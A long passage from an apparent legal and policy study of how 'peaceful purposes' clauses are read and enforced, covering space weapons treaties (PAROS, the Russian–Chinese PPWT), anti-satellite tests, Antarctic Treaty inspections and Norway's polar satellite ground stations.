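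The new mandate is hard to reconcile with what the European governments said in 1988. A satellite network for defence is not a "civil, non-military" project, so the mandate fits Article II only if "peaceful" now means "non-aggressive". The members have a better legal basis for this change than most states that rely on practice, because they are the parties to ESA's convention and a resolution they adopt together is direct evidence of their agreement on the convention's meaning. The International Law Commission's caution about amending treaties through practice still weakens their case somewhat.

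A formal amendment would have needed acceptance by all 23 member states, including neutral ones such as Austria, Ireland and Switzerland. The new programme is optional, so a government with doubts can decline to pay for it without blocking the others. This makes an open dispute over Article II less likely, but it also lets a neutral country belong to an agency with a defence mandate without its parliament voting on the change.

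### What moved the readings

Interpretations of "peaceful use" changed with the least opposition when armed forces used technology that had become ordinary. A navy that used Inmarsat was buying the same service as a shipping company, so no government had to announce a military space programme. Defence satellites required a public decision and a large budget, and Japan and ESA's members approved them only after a threat had made them easier to justify. This fits Persoz's argument that fear of rivals can spread a permissive reading, although in both cases industry and agencies were also looking for customers.

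The United States wanted its partners to share the cost of the space station, so it could not simply impose its definition of peaceful use in the talks. The partners' influence was limited because they could not build the station without the United States, but the European governments kept a stricter rule for the module they supplied. Japan's critics in 2008 had no comparable leverage, and their objections did not change the law.

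The station agreement does not hold partners to the standards of peaceful use they applied in 1988. Japan's laboratory reached the station in 2008, the year Japan passed its Basic Space Law, and Europe's arrived a few months earlier. Either partner could now accept defence research in its own laboratory as "non-aggressive", and the other partners have already agreed to leave that decision to it.

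## Attempts to ban weapons in space, 1978–2026

As more governments accepted military satellites as peaceful, those that wanted to keep weapons out of orbit asked for a specific ban. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, so a satellite may carry a gun, a laser or a conventional missile. No treaty in force names anti-satellite weapons, which disable or destroy satellites and can be fired from the ground, a ship, an aircraft or another satellite. Destroying another country's satellite would normally break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but a state may build an anti-satellite missile and test it on one of its own satellites.

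Both superpowers used this freedom early. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on a Pacific island for use against satellites. From 1968 the Soviet Union tested a spacecraft that approached its target in orbit and exploded beside it.

### PAROS and the quarrel over where to discuss it

In 1978 the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament called for negotiations "in order to prevent an arms race in outer space". As NTI's *PAROS Treaty* explains, many states thought the existing treaties were insufficient because they banned only weapons of mass destruction. American and Soviet diplomats held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement.

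The prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS) became a regular UN subject in 1981. That August, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against stationing weapons of any kind in orbit. The draft expressly covered reusable manned spacecraft, which meant the American space shuttle, but it let states keep anti-satellite weapons on the ground. Western governments wanted to begin with anti-satellite weapons, which the Soviet Union had been testing. The General Assembly adopted one resolution for each approach.

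Both resolutions went to the Geneva body now called the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the committee that negotiated the Seabed Treaty. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A special committee on PAROS met there from 1985 to 1994, but it could only examine the subject. The United States, which had begun research on missile defence in space in 1983, would not agree to negotiate a treaty. For years after the committee lapsed, China and the United States disagreed over whether talks on space had to accompany talks on nuclear bomb material.

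The UN also has a Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which negotiated the Outer Space Treaty. At a UN conference in Vienna in 1982, many developing countries wanted the committee to take up weapons as well. The United States answered that the committee dealt only with peaceful uses and that military questions belonged in disarmament bodies. This argument was awkward because the United States regarded its own military satellites as peaceful. The US position had a practical justification, since disarmament delegations had the military expertise, but it also kept the subject in a body where the United States could block negotiations.

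Russia and China also came to insist on the Geneva conference. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Russia told the conference that the two countries did not envisage "any tracks parallel" to it. In 2010 China called it the appropriate forum, according to a United Nations meeting summary. They insisted on it because it could negotiate a binding treaty, although by then it had not agreed on one since 1996.

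### The Russian–Chinese draft treaty

In June 2002 China, Russia and five other countries gave the Conference on Disarmament an outline of a treaty to ban weapons in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which banned space-based missile defences, lapsed that month. Four years later the Chinese delegate Cheng Jingye accepted that space still contained no weapons but said this was no excuse for "sitting idly by", according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Discussion on Importance of Preventing an Arms Race* (2006).

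Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented a full draft of a treaty on 12 February 2008. The treaty, which diplomats call the PPWT, would prevent the placement of weapons in space and the threat or use of force against objects there. The sponsors' 2014 revision appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014).

The sponsors concede in the preamble that existing agreements are "unable to fully prevent the placement of weapons in outer space". A draft UN General Assembly resolution of the same year similarly states that existing space law does not by itself guarantee the prevention of an arms race. These admissions are significant because they come from governments that wanted a wider ban.

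Article I defines a "weapon in outer space" as an object in space, or a component of one, that was "produced or converted" to do certain kinds of harm. These include destroying or damaging objects in space, in the air or on the ground, or disrupting their normal functioning. A satellite built to jam other satellites would therefore be a weapon even if it did no physical damage.

An object counts as "placed in outer space" if it orbits the Earth at least once, or follows part of an orbit before leaving it. This definition would cover a warhead that enters orbit and comes down before completing a circuit, like the one McNamara said in 1967 was not covered by the Outer Space Treaty. It would not cover an ordinary ballistic missile or a missile fired from the ground at a satellite, because neither enters orbit.

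Article II bans parties from placing any weapons in outer space and from threatening or using force against one another's space objects. These are the treaty's two main bans. In the 2008 draft, force meant any hostile action, including temporary disruption and deliberately changing a satellite's orbit. The 2014 draft covers only actions "intended to inflict damage" on another state's object, so it probably does not cover ground-based jamming that leaves no lasting effect. A threat now requires a clear expression of intent, so owning an anti-satellite missile does not count as one.

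Article III uses the phrase "peaceful purposes", again without defining it, but only to preserve the freedom to use space. Article IV preserves the right of self-defence. A party could presumably rely on that right to disable a satellite guiding an invasion, but could not sensibly use it to justify stationing weapons in orbit in advance, because every government would say its weapons were for defence and the ban on placement would have no effect.

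In Article V the parties recognize the need for verification but leave it to a possible later protocol. Until then they may exchange information voluntarily. Article X requires twenty ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, including those of all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States could therefore block it by declining to ratify.

### The American objections and the replies

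The United States gave its detailed answer in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative* (2008). It objected mainly that the draft left states free to develop, test and deploy anti-satellite weapons on land, at sea and in the air. On 11 January 2007, China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The United States concluded that the draft would arguably have permitted this test because it prohibited only "hostile" actions. The 2014 revision permitted such a test more clearly, since it defined force as action against other states' satellites.

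The ban also allowed a party to prepare to break it quickly. The party could develop orbital weapons, test them on suborbital flights and store them on the ground, then launch them in a crisis.

The sponsors' supporters replied that the treaty did restrict weapons on the ground, by prohibiting their use. In slides defending the draft, Liu describes it as aimed at "banning the behaviors rather than the weapon itself". That is correct for attacks on satellites, but the ban on placement covers weapons themselves, and only those in space. Because the treaty would ban interceptors in orbit but not ground-launched missiles, it would favor countries with many such missiles over those that preferred interceptors. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* points out that the revised draft did not fix this.

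The American complaint would have been more convincing if the United States had offered to ban ground-launched weapons. Instead, the same paper said that nobody could design a verifiable ban on either ground-launched or space-based weapons. It also said that further limits on space-based systems were not in the American national interest, so the United States would have refused to negotiate even on a draft that covered every ground-launched missile. The policy softened in 2010, when the Obama administration said it would consider arms control in space if it was equitable and verifiable.

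The two sides disagreed about when to settle verification. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2012) said that the treaty itself or a supplementary protocol could cover it. The United States would not accept an agreement that left essential provisions for later. The American paper also cited earlier statements by Russian officials that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was unrealistic. Liu argues that verification is "not indispensable", since the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 do without it. The second example weakens the argument, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining that convention.

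The sponsors did meet some lesser objections in their 2014 draft. The 2008 draft would have let a simple majority amend the treaty and given its executive body an undefined power to end violations. The 2014 draft requires consensus for amendments and has the body refer unresolved cases to the General Assembly or the Security Council. *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* (Gandenberger, 2014) reports that American officials gave a preliminary reply the day the new draft was presented and remained opposed. Their tone was harsher by August 2018, when Yleem Poblete, the American assistant secretary for arms control, called such efforts "hollow and hypocritical", according to Shephard Media's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty*.

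### A satellite with a robotic arm

A satellite with a robotic arm can refuel a working satellite or tow away a dead one. In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 moved a defunct navigation satellite into a disposal orbit. The same kind of arm could bend the antenna on a rival's satellite or push the satellite off course.

Under the 2008 draft, a device was a weapon only if somebody had "specially produced or converted" it to do harm. Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* identified this as a significant weakness. If a company built one satellite for repairs and an air force ordered an identical one for attacks, only the air force's satellite would be a weapon. The 2014 draft dropped "specially" and added components, so a satellite's robotic arm alone might count as a weapon, but that still depends on what somebody made it for.

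Neither draft specifies whether a state "converts" a repair satellite by sending it new instructions. If so, an inspector could not see the conversion. The Seabed Treaty's ban on facilities "specifically designed" for nuclear weapons mostly avoids this problem, because a missile silo looks different from an oil platform.

The ban on force is easier to apply. If a state deliberately uses the arm to snap off a foreign satellite's antenna, both drafts prohibit the act, even if the satellite with the arm is not a weapon. The 2008 draft also covers deliberate changes of orbit, so it prohibits towing the foreign satellite, undamaged, to an orbit where it is useless. Under the 2014 draft, a state that did this could argue that it had not damaged anything.

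### Rules on behaviour

Nobody could reliably tell a weapon from a repair satellite, so some governments preferred to limit what states do in orbit. From 2008 the European Union promoted a voluntary code of conduct, but the talks collapsed in 2015, partly because many states objected that the UN had not authorized them. In 2020 Britain led a General Assembly resolution on "responsible behaviours" in space. Russia and China saw this approach as a distraction from a binding treaty. Russia also objected that a few Western governments would decide what counted as responsible, which was a reasonable objection because the word is no more precise than "peaceful".

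In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 the United States offered a more exact rule when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly directly from Earth to their targets.

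In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. More than thirty governments have made the pledge, though most of them had no such missile to test.

Compliance with the pledge is much easier to check than compliance with the PPWT would be, because radars in several countries can detect a cloud of debris and no one has to decide whether a satellite is a weapon. But the pledge is voluntary and narrow. It allows a state to own the missiles, to test them against an empty point in space and to test weapons fired from other satellites. It also does not cover the use of these weapons in war.

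Critics could add that the United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite. In February 2008, eight days after Lavrov presented the PPWT, the US Navy shot down a failing American satellite with a modified missile defence interceptor. Washington said that the satellite's toxic fuel was a danger to people. Each side had proposed to restrict what it could most easily do without. The American pledge would have ruled out China's 2007 test, which the Russian–Chinese treaty probably would have allowed. The treaty would also ban conventional interceptors in orbit, which the pledge does not cover.

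This split continued in the UN working groups. A group on responsible behaviour met in 2022 and 2023 but ended without an agreed report because Russia objected. In late 2023 the General Assembly approved two new groups, a British-backed one on norms and a Russian-backed one on a treaty. Governments merged them a year later to avoid duplicate talks. The merged group may discuss both voluntary norms and binding rules, and is scheduled to run from 2025 to 2028, according to the timeline in VCDNP's *The History of PAROS* (2025).

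### The alleged nuclear weapon and the veto of 2024

In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. American officials later said it would carry a nuclear warhead. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, including those of neutral countries and probably Russia's own. President Putin denied any such plan and said that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space.

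The Americans connected the project with Kosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit with high radiation. Russia said it was testing electronics there. Mallory Stewart, an American assistant secretary of state, replied that the radiation was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia had described. The United States has not published the intelligence behind its allegation, so outsiders can judge only whether the orbit fits the Russian explanation.

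The United States and Japan put a resolution to the UN Security Council on 24 April 2024. It affirmed the duty under Article IV not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop such weapons for that purpose. Russia asked why the text covered only weapons of mass destruction. Russia and China tried to extend it to all weapons in space, but their amendment failed. Thirteen members then voted for the resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. In May, a Russian resolution with the wider ban won only seven votes, two fewer than it needed.

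Article IV still binds Russia despite its veto, and the veto does not prove that Russia intends to break the rule. Russia could object in good faith to the passage on development, since Article IV prohibits placing the weapon but does not mention building it. But Russia could have agreed to everything else without taking on new legal obligations, and its demand for a wider ban does not explain why it blocked the narrower one.

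Neither government claimed that a nuclear weapon in orbit would be lawful. Because the Outer Space Treaty specifically bans such weapons, they could dispute only the facts of what Russia was building and what Kosmos 2553 was for. The treaty provides for no inspections in orbit that could settle the dispute.

### Interceptors, tests and the talks in 2026

Meanwhile, American plans to put conventional weapons in orbit had returned. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls space-based interceptors the most contentious part of President Trump's missile defence programme. The interceptors would have to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. A satellite in low orbit soon passes out of range of any one launch site, so the United States would need a great many to keep one always in range. The constellation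 that Scoles (2026) describes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* does not yet exist.

DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that the first large tests of Golden Dome concerned command systems and software. The short time available for a decision affects those systems too. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant's *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, the programme's manager, said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. More automation would make it harder for a person to stop a mistaken attack on a civilian rocket.

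On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, disclosed that the Space Force already had "on-orbit space control weapons". He did not say what they were, but described them as able to defend American forces "against hostile adversary action" (Meduza, *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed*, 2026). Associated Press' *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) said that treaties had long reserved space for peaceful purposes only. However, the peaceful purposes duty does not apply in orbit, where Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty allows the weapons if they are conventional.

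Russia pledged in 2004 not to be the first to place weapons in space, and the General Assembly has encouraged other states to make the same pledge since 2014. Because of the disclosure, a government that made the pledge can now argue that the United States went first.

China tested a weapon of this kind in October. A Chinese satellite fired a projectile to try to intercept a missile launched from the Earth, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon in space and said China had tried to hide the test behind a surface-to-air launch. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander*, notes that Paparo's remarks leave it unclear whether the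 ground-launched missile was the target or only a cover. It is also unclear whether the interception worked.

China's own draft treaty never entered into force, so China was not legally bound by it. But the satellite would count as a "weapon in outer space" under Article I of the draft, and placing it in orbit would break Article II. China's foreign ministry has not answered questions about the test, and China still says that it opposes the weaponization of space. After October, that position is hard to take at face value. The United States has changed its position more openly. Meink said that the country had long restricted its own space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, but that continuing to restrict them had become "irresponsible".

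The test is also relevant to the old argument that a ban could not be verified. Reports identified the satellite as Shiyan-33, partly from features visible in pictures that a commercial satellite had taken of it in orbit, including one from August, about two months before the test. Such pictures could help to verify a ban on purpose-built launchers, but they would not show what the owner of a robotic arm intended to do with it.

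The UN working group finished its second year in Geneva with "arguably very little" to show for it, according to a Breaking Defense report summarized in Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, said the rival governments seemed to be living in two different worlds. The working group has two more years, but its task has become harder. A ban on placing weapons in orbit would now require the United States to give up weapons it has acknowledged deploying, whereas in 2025, as far as the public knew, it had only a plan to give up.

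## Antarctic inspections, 1963–2026

The Antarctic Treaty lets about half of its parties inspect any station on the continent without asking permission, whereas the Outer Space Treaty gives no right to inspect satellites. Parties have carried out these Antarctic inspections since 1963, which makes Antarctica the best place to see how far inspectors can enforce a peaceful purposes clause.

### What Article VII allows

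The right to inspect belongs to the Consultative Parties, the countries that make decisions at the treaty's regular meetings. The twelve original signatories have this status permanently. A country that joined later has it, and can send inspectors, only while it does substantial research in Antarctica. In November 2025 there were 29 Consultative Parties and 29 other members, according to Muntean and Sánchez's *Increase Collaboration with South America to Protect U.S. Antarctic Interests*. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked for consultative status at the May 2026 treaty meeting in Hiroshima, but the meeting did not reach the necessary consensus.

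A Consultative Party appoints observers from its own nationals and gives their names to the other Consultative Parties, but it does not have to say where they will go. Each observer has "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area of Antarctica. Stations, installations and equipment must be open to them, as must ships and aircraft at the places where they load or unload cargo or people. A warship that is only sailing through the Southern Ocean does not have to admit them. Under Article VIII, the observers answer only to their own country's courts, so a host cannot arrest them for what they do on an inspection. Their government reports the findings to the other Consultative Parties.

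Consultative Parties may also observe any area from the air, although they seldom do. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, recommend doing so more often because aircraft can reach remote stations and would help countries that own few ships. Muntean and Sánchez consider in-person visits more effective. An aircraft can photograph a new runway or a line of vehicles, but inspectors have to enter a building to see what is inside.

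The last part of Article VII requires every party, including those without the right to inspect, to tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its occupied stations and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring to Antarctica. Inspectors can then compare what a government announced with what they find.

### Why Washington wanted to inspect alone

The United States insisted that each country be able to organize its own inspections. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* traces this to American difficulties with multinational inspections during the Korean War. A team from several countries has to agree on where to go and what it saw, which gives any member a chance to obstruct the inspection. William Muntean, who wrote the study, is a former State Department official who led the American inspection of 2020, so he knows the system well but is not neutral.

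The United States also hoped to set an example for arms control. Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation in 1959, told the Senate that the government wanted later agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. He expected Antarctica to provide "practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection". Some senators doubted that the Soviet Union could be trusted to keep the treaty, but the Senate approved it by 66 votes to 21.

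Press and McGee say the Antarctic precedent prepared the way for inspection under the Outer Space Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The influence on the Outer Space Treaty is plausible, since the drafters copied other parts of the Antarctic text, though they added a condition of reciprocity and a duty to give notice. The claim about missiles is weaker, because opening a weather station was a small concession for Moscow and did not make it easier to open a missile base. The Soviet Union still kept inspectors out of its missile bases in 1972 and admitted them only under the 1987 treaty, 23 years after Americans had first inspected Soviet stations in Antarctica.

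### Who inspects

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964 with inspections that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk instructed the American team to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. President Johnson reported the results to Congress. The inspecting governments started early, visited friends as well as rivals and published what they found, which made it harder for anyone to treat a visit as an accusation.

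The parties had carried out 60 inspections by early 2024, according to Secretariat figures cited by CSIS. Twelve countries took part in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. The United States, Australia and Britain have inspected most consistently. The Soviet Union made little use of its right to inspect in Antarctica, probably because it opposed inspections around the world. Russia joined the United States for two inspections in 2012, and China carried out one in 1990 and one in 2015.

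Published counts of the American inspections disagree. A State Department text in HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* calls the February 2020 visit the fifteenth, and the first since 2012. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) counts the January 2026 visit as the sixteenth. But the CSIS study gives 17 by early 2024, which would make the latest the eighteenth. It counts two since 2013, only one of them "full", so at least part of the difference is probably a smaller visit that the State Department did not number. Counts also differ for Britain (seven or eight) and Australia (ten or eleven).

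These totals are a poor measure of how much each country has seen. Britain's eight inspections covered 138 sites, more than any other country's, while the American team of 2020 covered five sites. Countries with territorial claims also tend to inspect the areas they claim, where they have ships and want to know what others are doing. Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else, and Britain has done so only twice. Australia is the main exception.

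Many stations have never been inspected. Press and McGee attribute this to the weather and the cost of ships and aircraft. Molodezhnaya, once the Soviet Union's largest Antarctic station, had no ground inspection between 1983 and 2020, although the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* records that Australia observed it from the air in 2010. Most stations are on the coast, so inspection depends heavily on ships that can get through ice. The United States has withdrawn two icebreaking research vessels from the region and relies on one ageing heavy icebreaker, the *Polar Star*, whose main job is to open the sea route to McMurdo.

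### The Ross Sea, 2020

The American inspection of February 2020 lasted five days and used the *Polar Star*. The team came from the State Department, the Coast Guard and two civilian science agencies. It inspected South Korea's Jang Bogo station, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, a runway that Italy was building, a protected area, and a site on Inexpressible Island where China had been building since 2017.

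The United States had given the other parties the inspectors' names in December 2019 without saying where they would go. About 36 hours before reaching Jang Bogo, the team told all three stations that it was coming. The treaty does not require such notice, but it is a customary courtesy that avoids disrupting work and reduces the risk of an accident on arrival. By not telling New Zealand, which claims the area, the team made the point that a territorial claim gives no say over inspections.

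The inspectors had access to every part of the buildings at all three stations. They found no weapons, explosives or military equipment, and concluded that nobody had violated the treaty's rules on peaceful use. They reported military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, but not at the Chinese one, which had attracted the most suspicion. Article I allows military personnel to support research, so their presence was not a breach.

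Much of the visit had little to do with arms control. The United States wanted to know whether aircraft bound for McMurdo could land on the Italian runway when bad weather closed their own, instead of flying back to New Zealand. The main concern in the report was that an emergency at one of the three stations might draw people and equipment away from McMurdo. The inspectors also pressed China to finish the environmental assessment for its station, which China did in October 2021. This practical business is probably part of the reason the hosts welcomed the team, but it also takes up some of the little time inspectors have at each station.

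Australian inspectors had visited the same Chinese site on 5 January, about a month earlier, so two governments checked it independently in one season. Both teams saw the station while it was still being built, so neither could tell what equipment it would contain. China opened the finished station, Qinling, in February 2024.

### The Larsemann Hills, 2026

On 22 January 2026 the State Department said that American officials had made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, a coastal area of East Antarctica. The stations are close together, so one trip could cover all four countries. Including Australia, an ally, made it harder for China or Russia to say that the United States had singled them out. The department said that the team was checking compliance with the bans on military activity and mining, and with rules on safety and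 research.

The inspection included China's Zhongshan station. *Pole to Pole*, from Newsweek's China Decoded newsletter, recalls comments made at the time by Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official. Gray said the administration believed that China was militarizing some of its bases and had undeclared military personnel there, and probably intelligence officers too. He offered no evidence. If he is right about the personnel, China broke the duty to declare them, but it broke Article I only if their work was not peaceful.

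The United States submitted a report on the inspection to the Hiroshima meeting. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the parties "welcomed" it, but does not summarize the findings or any debate about them. China and Russia are both Consultative Parties and would have been unlikely to welcome a report accusing them of militarizing Antarctica. That is a reason to doubt that the inspectors found a serious breach, though diplomats also "welcome" reports they dislike. The parties' response does not prove Gray wrong, because his claim was about "bases" in general and the team visited only one Chinese station.

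Outsiders usually struggle to follow such discussions because the meetings are closed to the media. In 2026 the treaty's Secretariat published the minutes less than a month after the meeting, possibly the fastest release yet, according to Walters (2026) in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for more openness.

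### Soldiers nobody declares

Governments used to send their advance notices as diplomatic notes. In 2012 they agreed to use a shared online database, the Electronic Information Exchange System, and to report some things the treaty does not mention, such as research rockets. But by the 2023 meeting, only ten of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years, and the number filing had fallen by 20 per cent over that period. Many of the reports left out information that the treaty requires.

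China filed no reports from 2017 to 2022, while it was building on Inexpressible Island, and has since filed reports for two seasons. According to CSIS, the Secretariat has indicated that almost no party ever reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires this and several countries' armed forces openly work in Antarctica.

The notice is useful even when everyone knows that a government's air force flies the supplies, though some governments may think it pointless then. If nearly everyone ignores the duty, a breach reveals very little. Suppose that inspectors find ten army engineers at a station whose government declared none. If other governments reliably declared their soldiers, the omission would look like concealment. As things stand, the government can say that it forgot a form that hardly anyone fills in. Missing notices also leave inspectors with less information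 when they use the database to prepare, as the American team did in 2020.

The parties know about the problem. In 2023 they adopted a decision updating what they must report (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, 2023). At Hiroshima they adopted a resolution recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to use the database. Governments already have a binding duty to declare soldiers, so another non-binding recommendation is unlikely to change much unless some of them begin to file full reports and ask the others why they have not.

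### What inspectors can and cannot see

A visit is a good way to check for what Article I names. A fort, a missile launcher or a large store of ammunition is too big to remove in the day and a half of warning that stations had in 2020, though a crew could hide a few rifles in that time. Inspectors would see a military manoeuvre only if they arrived during it, but an exercise big enough to matter needs ships, aircraft and fuel, which other countries would probably notice.

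People are harder to check than buildings. Inspectors can count the people at a station and ask who employs them, but Article VII gives access to places and equipment, and does not oblige anyone to answer questions or hand over personnel files. The checklists that the parties have agreed on for inspectors are only advisory. Some military officers are glaciologists, so an officer in civilian clothes who gives that as his profession may be telling the truth.

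Inspectors are least likely to learn how a station's data is used. Two stations could receive satellite data with identical equipment, one for a weather service and the other for an army's targeting staff, and both would send the data out of Antarctica over an ordinary communications link. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to follow the data to an office in the operator's capital, where the Antarctic Treaty gives no right of entry. Even the operator might not know whether the data will have a military use, because an army can ask for the recordings years after a scientist made them.

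Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, argues that unannounced inspections are the most efficient way to answer questions about dual-use equipment. This is true of questions about what the equipment is and whether it matches its owner's declaration. The CSIS study, more cautiously, calls knowing what equipment is there "the first step", and suggests adding fields for such equipment to the database if the existing reports are not enough. That would help inspectors notice an undeclared antenna, but the description of its purpose would still come from its owner.

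This is a serious limit, because under Article I whether most activities are lawful depends on their purpose. Inspectors can enforce the ban on forts and weapons tests fairly well, but they can do much less to enforce the general rule that Antarctica is for peaceful purposes only, at least when the disputed activity is collecting information.

### Whether inspection deters

Muntean reports that no team had found a violation of Article I in more than sixty inspections up to 2025. He believes that inspections deter violations as well as detect them. Qinling station, for example, took about seven years to build, and inspectors from two countries arrived in the third year. A government planning a fort would have to expect inspectors before it was finished, and would know that they might publish photographs. The fort would also give other countries a reason to build their own.

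The clean record does not prove, however, that inspections deterred violations. The record would be the same if nobody wanted to commit any, and Antarctica's military value has been low for most of the treaty's life. It would also be the same if violations had happened at stations that nobody visited. Inspections also deter less when they are rare. By the State Department's count, the United States made no inspections for a little over seven years before February 2020, and almost six more years passed before the next. CSIS recommends one every three to five years. Inspectors come in the southern summer, when ships can reach the coast, so a station's winter crew can be fairly sure of months without an inspection.

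Even rare inspections probably deter large, lasting violations such as building a fort, because inspectors who miss the fort one season can still find it the next. This reasoning barely applies to a satellite receiver with both military and scientific uses, because its owner can show it openly to every inspector.

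## Satellite ground stations in Svalbard and Antarctica

Norway has satellite ground stations near both poles, in places where treaties restrict military activity. SvalSat stands on a plateau in Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago under Norwegian sovereignty. It opened in 1997 and has more than 150 antennas, according to the OECD's *Norway*. TrollSat has operated at Norway's Troll research station in Antarctica since 2007. Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT) runs both stations. The state company Space Norway and the defence contractor Kongsberg each own half of KSAT.

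### Why polar antennas matter

Most weather and imaging satellites fly in orbits that pass near both poles on every circuit, while the Earth turns beneath them. A satellite 800 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 101 minutes, so it completes a little over 14 circuits a day. An antenna can communicate with the satellite when it is at least 5 degrees above the horizon, which means it is over a point within about 2,500 kilometres of the antenna.

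Each track crosses the equator about 2,800 kilometres west of the one before. A station there covers a circle 5,000 kilometres wide, so it averages 1.8 northbound and 1.8 southbound passes a day, or three to four in all. At 45 degrees north the tracks are closer together, and a station gets about five passes a day by the same calculation. These passes come in two groups, about eight hours apart.

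The tracks converge near the poles. eoPortal, an online directory of Earth observation missions, puts SvalSat at 78 degrees north, 12 degrees from the pole. The satellite's track comes within about 9 degrees of the pole on every circuit. Even when the satellite passes on the far side of the pole, it comes within 21 degrees of the station, or about 2,300 kilometres, so SvalSat can reach it on all 14 circuits.

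The Norwegian government's consultation paper on ground station rules, *Utkast til to forskrifter om etablering, drift og bruk av jordstasjon*, also gives 14 contacts a day for SvalSat and 26 for SvalSat and the Antarctic station together. With both stations, an operator usually waits less than an hour to collect new data. Weather forecasters and navies looking for ships both want this speed.

### "Warlike" and "peaceful"

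*The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) recognizes Norway's sovereignty over the archipelago on certain conditions. In Article 9, Norway promises not to create or allow any naval base there and not to build any fortification. The article adds that the territory "may never be used for warlike purposes". The treaty mentions "peaceful utilisation" only in its preamble.

Article 9 of the Svalbard Treaty is narrower than the Antarctic rule, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes only and bans measures of a military nature. A frigate's visit to a Svalbard port to display a naval presence, for example, is military but not warlike. Article 9 does not mention weapons tests or manoeuvres, and it gives other countries no right of inspection. It bans naval bases but does not mention air bases, so an objection to a military airfield would have to rely on the words "fortification" or "warlike purposes".

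The Norwegian government's *Framework under international law* reads Article 9 as covering acts of war and "activities for the purpose of waging war". On this reading, defensive measures and visits by naval ships are lawful. According to Moe and Jørgensen's *Russia's policy of presence in Svalbard* (2025), the Soviet Union argued that the article completely demilitarized the islands. Russia has a strong interest in keeping other armed forces out because Svalbard lies beside its Northern Fleet's route to the Atlantic.

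Russia still describes the treaty broadly. In March 2025 its foreign ministry said that the treaty provides for "exclusively peaceful development" and prohibits the use of Svalbard for military purposes, according to TASS's *Russia voices concern over militarization of Svalbard to Norway's envoy*. The preamble does not contain the word "exclusively", and Article 9 prohibits use for "warlike" rather than "military" purposes, so Norway has the better argument about the text.

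Norway's exception for defensive measures is harder to justify, because Article 9 does not distinguish between defensive and aggressive wars. Norway can reply that treaties rarely take away a sovereign's right to defend its own territory without saying so. That argument would not cover helping another country's armed forces, even when that country is defending itself.

### Norway's licences

Norway's rules for ground stations are probably stricter than either treaty requires. The government's consultation paper on a 2015 draft described a safety margin meant to avoid doubts about compliance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Svalbard Satellite Station*, the legal scholar Geir Ulfstein thinks that even downloading data in Svalbard from purely military satellites would be lawful.

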